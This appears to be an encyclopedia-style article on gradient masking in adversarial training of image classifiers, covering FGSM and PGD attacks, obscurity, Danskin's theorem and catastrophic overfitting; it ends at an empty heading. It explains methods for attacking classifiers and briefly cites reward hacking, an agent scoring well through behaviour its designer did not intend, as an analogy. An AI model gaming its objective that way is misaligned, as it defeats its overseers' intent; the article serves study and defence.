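# Gradient masking and weak inner maximization in adversarial training

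## Robust classification as a search for the worst case

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. At every training step, an algorithm looks for the change that hurts the classifier most, within a fixed limit, and the classifier then learns from the changed input. Computing the worst change exactly is impractical for a large neural network, so training relies on a short approximate search. If that search is weak, the classifier can appear robust after training but still be easy to fool. In gradient masking, the best-known form of this failure, the gradients that the search follows no longer lead to the damaging inputs, although those inputs still exist. Reinforcement learning agents and planners that train against a learned opponent depend on a search in much the same way.

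In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, deliberate changes to an input make otherwise accurate classifiers fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration. Shifting the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record made a network label it a gibbon. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", notes that its usage has drifted and that the field has no standard definition. A sufficient working definition for image classifiers is an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of a real input x and that the classifier gets wrong.

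The number ε is the perturbation budget. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel at once by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this is a crude model of what a real attacker can do. They defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

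A claim of robustness also has to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and knows how any defense works. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the reverse, which is why Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (late 2025) also warns that a defense that works only in the black-box setting may be relying on secrecy.

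Random testing can easily miss failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average but not a maximum over a high-dimensional set, so the maximum has to be found by search.

### The min-max objective

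Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and δ is the change to the input. The loss ℓ is small when the network is confidently right, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization is the problem of attacking a given network at a given input, and the outer minimization is the problem of choosing weights for which even the best attack achieves little. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. The formulation is appealing here because a value close to zero for the whole expression guarantees that no allowed change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

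However, this guarantee holds only for the exact maximum. In practice, computers run an inner search for it, and the two standard searches follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so adding a change δ raises it by about g·δ, where g is the gradient at x. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This raises the linearized loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which Zhao (2026) derives from Hölder's inequality in *From Approximation to Emergence*. FGSM takes this step, so it exactly solves a simplified problem in which the loss is linear.

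Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops the assumption that one slope describes the whole allowed region. It takes a small step of size α, pulls the result back into the allowed set, computes a new gradient there and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range of brightness. The loop usually starts from a random point in the allowed set. Practitioners often run it several times from different starting points, and call these runs restarts.

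### Both attacks on two pixels

Suppose a linear classifier is given an "image" with two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.5). It computes the score s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The score here is 2.4 − 1.0 − 1 = 0.4, so the classifier answers "yes", which is the correct label. The budget is ε = 0.1.

With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−1.61, 0.80). Its signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1. The new input, (0.5, 0.6), has a score of 2.0 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.2. The classifier now outputs "no", so this input is an adversarial example.

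PGD with a step size of 0.04 reaches the same corner of the allowed square more slowly. The table shows PGD's path from the original image and from a random starting point.

| Steps taken | From the image: pixels | Score | From a random start: pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.40 | (0.67, 0.45) | 0.78 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.54) | 0.16 | (0.63, 0.49) | 0.54 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.58) | −0.08 | (0.59, 0.53) | 0.30 |
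| 3 | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.20 | (0.55, 0.57) | 0.06 |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.20 | (0.51, 0.60) | −0.16 |
| 5 | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.20 | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.20 |

On the left, the third step would have landed on (0.48, 0.62), outside the budget, so the projection brought it back. The right side shows that an evaluator who stopped after three steps would have recorded this image as robust.

Finding the worst case for a linear classifier doesn't require the loop. The lowest reachable score is s − ε(|4| + |−2|) = 0.4 − 6ε, so the answer flips exactly when ε exceeds 0.4/6, or about 0.067. FGSM is exact here, so its failure at ε = 0.05 proves that no perturbation within that budget can flip the answer. The same sum explains why high-dimensional inputs are fragile, since small contributions from hundreds of pixels add up in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten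 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

Random noise lacks this coordination, so its contributions mostly cancel. In the same paper, a neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. Networks trained on random noise of the same size had similar error rates (86.2% and 90.4% in two versions), while training on FGSM inputs lowered the error rate to 17.9%. This result made adversarial training look promising, but the test used the same attack that had generated the training data.

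### True risk, measured risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap between the exact problem and the search a name and a formula. The adversarial risk L is the average loss at the worst allowed input:

L(θ) = E [ sup over x′ within ε of x of ℓ(θ, x′, y) ]

Since nobody can compute this for a large network, evaluators pick an attack f, say PGD with a certain number of steps, and measure the average loss at the inputs that f returns:

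L̂(θ, f) = E [ ℓ(θ, f(θ, x, y), y) ]

The difference is the classifier's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Obscurity can never be negative, because the attack returns one of the allowed inputs, and its loss cannot exceed the highest loss among them. If ℓ counts mistakes, then 1 − L̂ is the robust accuracy that papers report, and it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the two-pixel example, the three-step search from the random start gives L̂ = 0 for that image, while L = 1.

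An imperfect search for adversarial examples can therefore only overestimate a classifier's robustness. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier on it, regardless of how good the attack was. When a search finds nothing, either the classifier is robust or the search was poor, and the measured robust accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that a defense's designer has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

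Ordinary test loss, by contrast, is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. It may be too high or too low on a given sample of held-out images, but the error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. More images do not correct the underestimate caused by a weak attack. They only give a more precise estimate of L̂, the loss under that attack, and a narrow confidence interval around it can mislead readers into thinking the worst-case loss is known just as precisely. Running more attacks does help. Because every attack errs by underestimating the worst-case loss, an evaluator can run several and keep the highest loss for each image. With each added attack, the combined figure can move closer to the true worst-case loss on those images but never further from it.

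The gap between measured and worst-case accuracy can be large. Uesato and colleagues examined a defense that had won a 2017 competition and that passes each image through a cleaning network before classification. Its designers had evaluated it with a transfer attack, using adversarial examples computed on the classifier without the cleaning network. Under that attack, the defended system kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 2 brightness levels. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The full system's gradients were usable, but the designers' evaluation had searched for adversarial examples on the classifier alone.

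### Why a search falls short

Even a search on the right network can miss, and it matters which defect is responsible because each has a different cure.

One defect is in the objective. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but "wrong" is a yes-or-no quantity with no useful gradient, so attacks maximize a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class). *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the input with the highest loss can be one the classifier gets right, even when the attacker could reach one it gets wrong. To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two inputs. At input A, the correct class gets probability 0.11, another gets 0.09 and the remaining eight get 0.10 each. At input B, the correct class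 gets 0.49 and a wrong one gets 0.51. The loss is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so maximizing cross-entropy perfectly selects A, which is classified correctly, even though B is misclassified.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found signs of this in a real network. They ran PGD on an adversarially trained image classifier and examined the failed attacks. Some had raised the loss as much as the successful ones. In the most extreme cases, the probability had spread over many classes, but none overtook the correct class.

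A simple fix is to have the attacker maximize the margin, which is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The fix is needed only with three or more classes, because with two the logistic loss increases with the margin. A positive margin is a misclassification by definition, and Robey and colleagues prove that an exact maximizer of the margin finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. But the proof applies only to exact maximizers, and changing the objective does not make the maximum easier to reach.

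Misleading gradients are a harder defect to fix. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, offer a thought experiment that also applies to the two-pixel classifier. If the classifier hides its score and reports only "yes" or "no", a tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and PGD both stay where they are. Every adversarial example remains, including (0.5, 0.6), which still gets the answer "no". An attacker can fit a smooth copy of the classifier, compute the same input on the copy, and submit it to the original. A nonzero gradient can also mislead. If the loss surface has a sharp ripple right at the data point, the slope there doesn't show how the loss changes a little further away.

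The search can also fail because it uses too few steps, too small a step size, or too few starting points. The right-hand columns of the table show a small example. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations to be sure that their attacks had converged, far more than would be practical at each step of training. More computation fixes this problem, but it often doesn't fix misleading gradients, because taking more steps in useless directions doesn't bring the search closer to the worst case.

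Xia and colleagues divide the error slightly differently, into three parts: the difference between the budget and the changes a human would actually overlook, the error from the stand-in objective, and all error from the search method, with gradient masking as the extreme case. They compare obscurity only to the third part. Under the formula of Uesato and colleagues, obscurity also includes the second part whenever ℓ counts mistakes, because any adversarial example that f fails to return adds to L − L̂, whatever the reason. It excludes only the error from the choice of budget.

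### Why training widens the gap

So far the classifier has stood still while someone attacked it. In adversarial training the weights change in response to the attack, and that changes the problem. Rearranging the definition of obscurity gives

L̂(θ, f) = L(θ) − Obscurity(θ, f)

Training lowers the left-hand side, which can fall because the true risk L falls, as the designer wants, or because obscurity rises. Weights that remove adversarial examples get the same low loss as weights that merely keep f from reaching them, so the objective does not favor removing them.

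Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training a sufficiently flexible network against one-step attacks has at least two very different kinds of global minimum. In one, no allowed input has a high loss. In the other, which they call degenerate, the loss surface curves so sharply near each data point that a linear approximation misses the damaging inputs, so the loss at the FGSM input is far below the true maximum. The degenerate minimum exists because the same weights determine both how well the network classifies and how well the attack works.

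Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step attacks on their adversarially trained networks produced inputs that were easy even for undefended networks to classify. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting, where the network memorizes what FGSM inputs look like. They compare this weakening to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where an agent scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designer did not intend. In some training runs the weakening happens suddenly, an event known as catastrophic overfitting.

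Gradient masking can arise even if the optimizer doesn't account for how the attack changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so gradient descent gets no information about how a change in the weights will alter the FGSM perturbation. The usual training step treats the perturbed input as fixed, a shortcut that Danskin's theorem justifies when the inner search has found a true maximum. A plausible explanation for masking is that training drifts to weights for which the attack finds only harmless inputs. The loss is then low, so training does little to move the weights back to values where the attack would work.

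The attack used in training is therefore about the worst choice for the final evaluation. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it even if it was the strongest attack known before training, because the weights have since been tuned against it. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make the training examples less dependent on the network being trained by adding adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples, but they are not the worst inputs for it either, and the method aims for robustness against black-box attackers.

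### Where the term comes from

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* to describe defenses that yield a model without useful gradients. Their simplest example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. They argued against such defenses by presenting an attack in which they queried the defended model for labels, trained a substitute network on those labels, computed adversarial examples on the substitute and transferred them to the defended model.

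Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM inputs with a budget of 0.15 and then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10% of the time when computed on the classifier itself and 39% of the time when computed on a substitute model. That ordering suggests gradient masking, because an attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. With a training budget of 0.3, both rates were around 1%, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes was more promising. The agreement between those two rates is weaker evidence than it looks, since both attacks took a single step.

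*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) refines the earlier definition to say that a defense masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. This covers gradients that are large but point the wrong way, as well as gradients that have vanished. It also makes masking a matter of degree, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) had recommended.

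Athalye and colleagues drew the distinction that matters most for an evaluator's next step, reserving "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it. The defense might use an operation with no derivative, make random changes to the input, or run a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes on the way back. The masking that Tramèr and colleagues found comes instead from the learned weights of an ordinary network in which every operation is differentiable. An attacker facing an obfuscated gradient can often identify the responsible component from the defense's description and work around it. Learned masking cannot be identified this way, because two networks with the same code can differ in whether they have it.

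## When an approximate inner search is good enough

Every practical inner search is approximate, so any adversarially trained network could have learned to mask its gradients. Yet networks trained with PGD have mostly kept their robustness under later, stronger attacks. The mathematical argument for expecting this has gaps, and most of the support is experimental.

### How the search result enters the weight update

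For each image in a small batch, PGD looks for a damaging change, δ̄. The training algorithm then holds δ̄ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the changed image, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ̄, y)

The learning rate η sets the step length. The designer wants to lower the worst-case loss at this image, φ(θ) = max over δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y).

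Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows when holding δ̄ fixed is legitimate. The set of allowed changes has to be compact (closed and bounded). The loss has to be differentiable in the weights for every allowed change, with a gradient that varies continuously in both the weights and the change. Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ*, y)

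Here δ* ranges over the exact maximizers, meaning all the changes that reach the highest loss. If there is only one, φ is differentiable and its gradient is the loss gradient at that maximizer.

Mądry and colleagues drew a broader corollary that covers any exact maximizer, unique or not. They concluded that if the loss gradient there is nonzero, the negative gradient is a descent direction for φ, so a small enough step in that direction lowers the worst-case loss. This would justify the update above whenever the inner search finds an exact maximizer.

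Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that real networks break the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss where it has no derivative. They set this aside because the kinks have measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give a version of the theorem that allows for kinks. The more serious problem is that this version still requires at least one exact maximizer, while PGD guarantees only a local maximum at best.

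### An update at the lesser maximum

A model with a single weight can show what can go wrong. Suppose the model predicts θ + x, the only data point is x = 0 with a target of 0, and the loss is the squared error. The attacker may shift x by any δ between −1 and 1, so the loss is (θ + δ)², which has a local maximum at each end of that range. With θ = 0.25, the true worst-case loss is 1.56, at δ = +1. The table shows how the result of one update with a learning rate of 0.1 depends on where the search ends.

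| Search ends at | Loss found | Gradient for θ | New θ | New loss at the same δ | New worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = +1 | 1.56 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| δ = −1 | 0.56 | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.96 |

A gradient search that starts below δ = −0.25 climbs to the lower maximum at δ = −1. The update computed there reduces the loss at that point from 0.56 to 0.36 but raises the true worst-case loss from 1.56 to 1.96, so obscurity, the gap between the two, grows from 1.0 to 1.6. If every search ended at −1, repeated updates would push θ toward 1, where the search would find a loss of zero and the true worst-case loss would be 4.

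Random starting points help considerably. A start drawn uniformly from the allowed range leads to the higher maximum 62.5% of the time, and the average value of θ after one update is 0.15, closer to the best value of 0. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, reasoning that the next pass would start from a different random point. This works on average in this example because more starting points lead to the higher maximum, but the search could miss a high, narrow peak on nearly every pass.

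A poor search result can also keep the weights from updating. Liang and colleagues consider the loss max(θx′, 0)² at θ = 1, with x′ between −1 and 1 and the original data point at 0. The loss is highest at x′ = 1, but its slope in x′ is zero at x′ = 0, so a gradient search that starts from the original data point stays there. The gradient for the weight is also zero there, so training stops.

Mądry and colleagues addressed local maxima by restricting the attacker to a smaller region S′ of the allowed set, in which the local maximum is the global one. The theorem then applies to S′, so the update is a descent direction for the restricted problem and lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found. In the one-weight model, S′ could be the interval from −1 to 0. The worst loss over that interval falls to 0.36, but the true worst case lies outside it, and its loss rises.

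So the argument doesn't prove that the loss falls over the whole allowed set, which is what matters. It also applies however poor the search is. Any input is the worst one in a region that contains only itself, so the same reasoning would cover an FGSM input. Yet Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM inputs with a budget of 8/255 got every image wrong under PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, and defends the method on its practical results, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

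### When several maximizers tie

The corollary can fail even when the inner search is exact. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that the update computed at an exact maximizer can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

The last step of the proof is wrong. Mądry and colleagues showed that moving the weights along the loss gradient raises φ, and inferred that moving them the opposite way lowers it. This inference is sound if there is only one maximizer, because reversing the direction then only reverses the sign of the slope. But when there are several, Danskin's formula gives the slope of φ in each direction as the largest of their slopes in that direction, so φ can rise both ways.

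Volkan Cevher gives a short example in his lecture slides. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the maximum loss over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is an exact maximizer. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a gradient descent step of any size makes θ negative and increases |θ|.

No update could have helped at θ = 0, since it is already the minimum, but the same thing can happen where improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two weights, and two tied maximizers have loss gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). To first order, a step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η and raises the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises by 3η. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

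Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, is designed to find that second kind of step. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains it, the method collects several adversarial examples for each image, forms weighted averages of their loss gradients, and picks the average with the smallest length. Here that average is (0, 1), so the update moves in the direction (0, −1).

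Exact ties between maximizers may be rare, but a near tie does the same harm once a step is long enough for the runner-up to overtake. Even so, PGD training can make progress when single updates raise the worst-case loss, as long as the search keeps finding whichever maximum is currently highest. In the two-weight example, the second maximizer has the higher loss after the bad step. If the next search finds it, the next update moves against (−2, 1), and both losses end up 2η below where they began.

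Experiments with the new method gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that the method improves robustness faster than PGD early in training, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales signals using the current batch's statistics). On networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, PGD training still does better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. The corollary is false, but nobody has shown that this is what limits ordinary PGD training.

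### How PGD-trained networks fared

If theory cannot guarantee that PGD comes close to the worst case, researchers can search for perturbations with higher loss than the ones it finds. Mądry and colleagues first searched with PGD itself, running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They let each run continue until the loss leveled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

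Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that an isolated, much higher maximum could exist. Because all 100,000 runs followed the same gradients, a network that masked its gradients could also produce a tight cluster of low losses. The result makes the lesser-maximum problem look mild, since most maxima are about equally bad. But the corollary of Danskin's theorem is least reliable in this situation, where many distant maxima have nearly equal losses.

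The CIFAR-10 network was trained against seven-step PGD with a random start, a step size of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8. It classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, and 46.8% under a PGD attack on the margin instead of the cross-entropy. In a transfer attack, which used seven-step PGD inputs computed on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. The attacks with access to the network's weights did more damage than the transfer attack, as one would expect if the gradients were informative.

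A better check is an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients. Uesato and colleagues trained a network by the same recipe and attacked it with SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from pairs of nearby inputs. Because the inputs in each pair are a measurable distance apart, fine ripples in the loss surface mislead this estimate less than they mislead an exact gradient. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, about two in their sample of 1,000. The two attacks also changed the margin by nearly the same amount on almost every image.

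Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", which seems right. SPSA was the weaker attack overall, so its failure to find more adversarial examples doesn't show that few remained. The result is more convincing when compared with those for other defenses in the same paper. Uesato and colleagues expected those defenses to be hiding adversarial examples, and attacks suited to each one cut accuracy to roughly 10% or less on all of them. They didn't expect adversarial training to be hiding any, and the stronger search found almost nothing new there.

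Athalye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two, which both used adversarial training. One of these was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

In 2020, AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, measured 44.0% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released, down from a previously reported 47.0%. The earlier attacks had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 3% of the test images, and the true gap could be larger because 44.0% is itself an upper bound. But PGD training largely held up compared with many other defenses. The same suite lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of 49 models by more than 10 points,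 and 8 of those by more than 30.

The evidence is less clear for the MNIST network. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts, so the shorter attack had missed about 4 points. In the AutoAttack evaluation, the gradient-free attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while the strongest gradient-based attacks reduced it only to 90.6%. Some masking is likely when a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones. Mądry and colleagues had noticed a possible cause in the network's weights. The first layer had learned thresholds that output zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. A pixel that stays below the threshold passes no gradient back, though a large enough change to it can still alter the output.

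A reliable inner search doesn't by itself make the worst-case loss low. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from unmodified images. Larger networks did better, and scale has driven much of the later progress. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested with AutoAttack at 8/255 in 2020, the best reached 59.5% accuracy under attack. In April 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using a much larger network and many synthetic training images.

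### How strong the training attack has to be

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), Wang and Zhang tested whether more search steps make adversarial training safer. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained in the usual way, with seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, to one trained with only two steps of 8 levels each. Both used a random start and a budget of 8 levels. The table shows each network's accuracy under a range of test attacks.

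| Test attack | Trained with 7 small steps | Trained with 2 large steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.2% |
| FGSM | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps of 8 | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps of 2 | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 2 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps of 2 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

The two networks are almost equally robust by this measure, but the two-step network takes much less computation to train. Each update takes three gradient computations, two for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eight in the usual recipe. The small advantage of seven-step training grows as the test attack gets stronger, from 0.1 points under FGSM to 1.0 under 100-step PGD. We would expect this pattern if the two-step network had slightly more gradient masking, but with 10,000 test images each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the increase could easily be chance.

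The two-step attack is stronger than it sounds. A random start can put a pixel at one edge of its allowed range, 16 levels from the other edge. Two steps of 8 cover that distance, while seven steps of 2 cover only 14. But the two-step attack computes the gradient at only two points, so it has less chance to correct its course. It is weaker as a test attack, with the usual network keeping 53.0% accuracy against it and 51.2% against the seven-step attack. That difference in strength evidently did little harm in training.

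Wang and Zhang inferred from the result that robustness might not come mainly from fitting strong adversarial examples. They pointed instead to the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, whose squared length averaged 395 on an undefended network and 3.8 on an adversarially trained one. But small gradients can be misleading evidence of robustness, because the loss may be flat throughout the allowed region or only where the attack searches. The training method that Wang and Zhang built on this idea, which also alters the labels, is an example. AutoAttack cut the accuracy of two models trained with it from a reported 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.4% and 26.9%.

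A more cautious reading is that a training attack needs to be strong enough that the network can't lower its training loss just by evading the attack. Judging by PGD tests, two steps from a random start seem to have been strong enough on CIFAR-10 at this budget, whereas the FGSM attack that Mądry and colleagues used was not. But if Wang and Zhang had tested the two-step network only with its own training attack, they would have credited it with 53.2% robust accuracy, 7 points more than it kept against a 100-step attack.

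## Training against a one-step attack

When the inner search takes a single gradient step, a network can reach a low training loss by making that step ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues described this degenerate minimum, in which the loss curves so sharply near each data point that the gradient there is a poor guide to nearby inputs with high loss.

### How a small dent defeats a single step

For example, suppose the attacker may brighten or darken a single pixel by up to 8 levels, and the loss at the pixel's original value is 1.0. The loss rises by 0.1 per level of brightening over most of the range, but falls by 0.3 per level within half a level of the original value. The loss is therefore 1.6 at +8, the worst case, and 0.4 at −8.

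FGSM measures the slope at the original value, where it is negative, and darkens the pixel by the full 8 levels. This lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.4. An attack with two steps of 4 levels moves to −4, where the slope is positive, and then back to 0, so it ends with the original loss of 1.0. Replacing the first step with a random one raises the average loss to 1.3, because half the time the attack moves to +4 and then to +8, for a loss of 1.6, and otherwise it ends at 0.

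Tramèr and colleagues found the same order in a real network, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. The table compares its error rates under four attacks, each with a budget of 16/256, with those of an undefended network of the same design. Both networks misclassify 22% of unmodified images.

| Attack | Errors, undefended network | Errors, network trained on one-step attacks |
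|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another undefended network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The one-step attack used in training overstates the trained network's robustness. Under that attack, the trained network makes far fewer errors than the undefended one. But perturbations computed on a different network cause more errors than those computed from its own gradients, and adding a random step before the gradient step more than doubles its error rate. This combination also works better against the trained network than two gradient steps do, so the gradient at the original image was a less effective first step than a random direction. On the undefended network, two gradient steps work better, as expected.

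The perturbations themselves had also become weaker. Those computed on the undefended network raised a third network's error rate to 39.2%, while those computed on the trained network raised it only to 31.1%. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on the undefended network, but only 7% on the trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A flat loss surface is another possible explanation, but the trained network's gradients were longer on average, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 for the undefended network.

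The effect is just as clear on handwritten digits. In the first version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on FGSM inputs with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and FGSM fooled it only 3.6% of the time. Using 0.05 of that budget for a random step before FGSM raised the rate to 34.1%. When they plotted the loss around one image, it rose steeply for a very short distance along the network's own gradient and then hardly changed, while following a second network's gradient led to an adversarial example.

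Mixing in adversarial examples from other, fixed networks reduced the masking. In two networks trained this way, the one-step attack's loss rose to 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's, and two gradient steps again beat the random-step attack. However, both networks remained about as vulnerable as before to attackers with access to the weights. Later transfer attacks cut the accuracy of the best network of this kind to 22%.

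### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

If a random step exposes gradient masking, training with a random step might prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on digit classification. The resulting network classified over 90% of inputs correctly under the random-step attack but only 18% under 20-step PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got much better results by starting each pixel at a uniformly random point in its allowed range, taking one gradient step from there, and clipping the result to the budget. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, tested with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts. The last row is for seven-step PGD training with the same accelerated schedule.

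| Training attack | Accuracy, unmodified images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues called the two failures in the table catastrophic overfitting. In these runs, robustness to PGD builds up for a while and then drops to zero, often within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still resists the one-step attack. Because the drop is so abrupt, they could salvage a failing run by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping training in time. In the first row's setting, this preserved 38.9% robust accuracy but left accuracy on unmodified images much lower, at 71.1%.

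"Fast is better than free" concludes that a defender doesn't need a strong attack during training. The evidence is good on MNIST, where the exact robustness of two small networks could be computed. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the one-step network was provably robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD network on 96.7%, so the one-step network's robustness at that budget wasn't an illusion caused by gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, the paper bases its claim that one-step training matches PGD training on a comparison with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported. The best one-step run was 4.6 points less robust than PGD training on the same schedule, though it took 12 minutes instead of 69.

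### Why a random start helps, and when it stops helping

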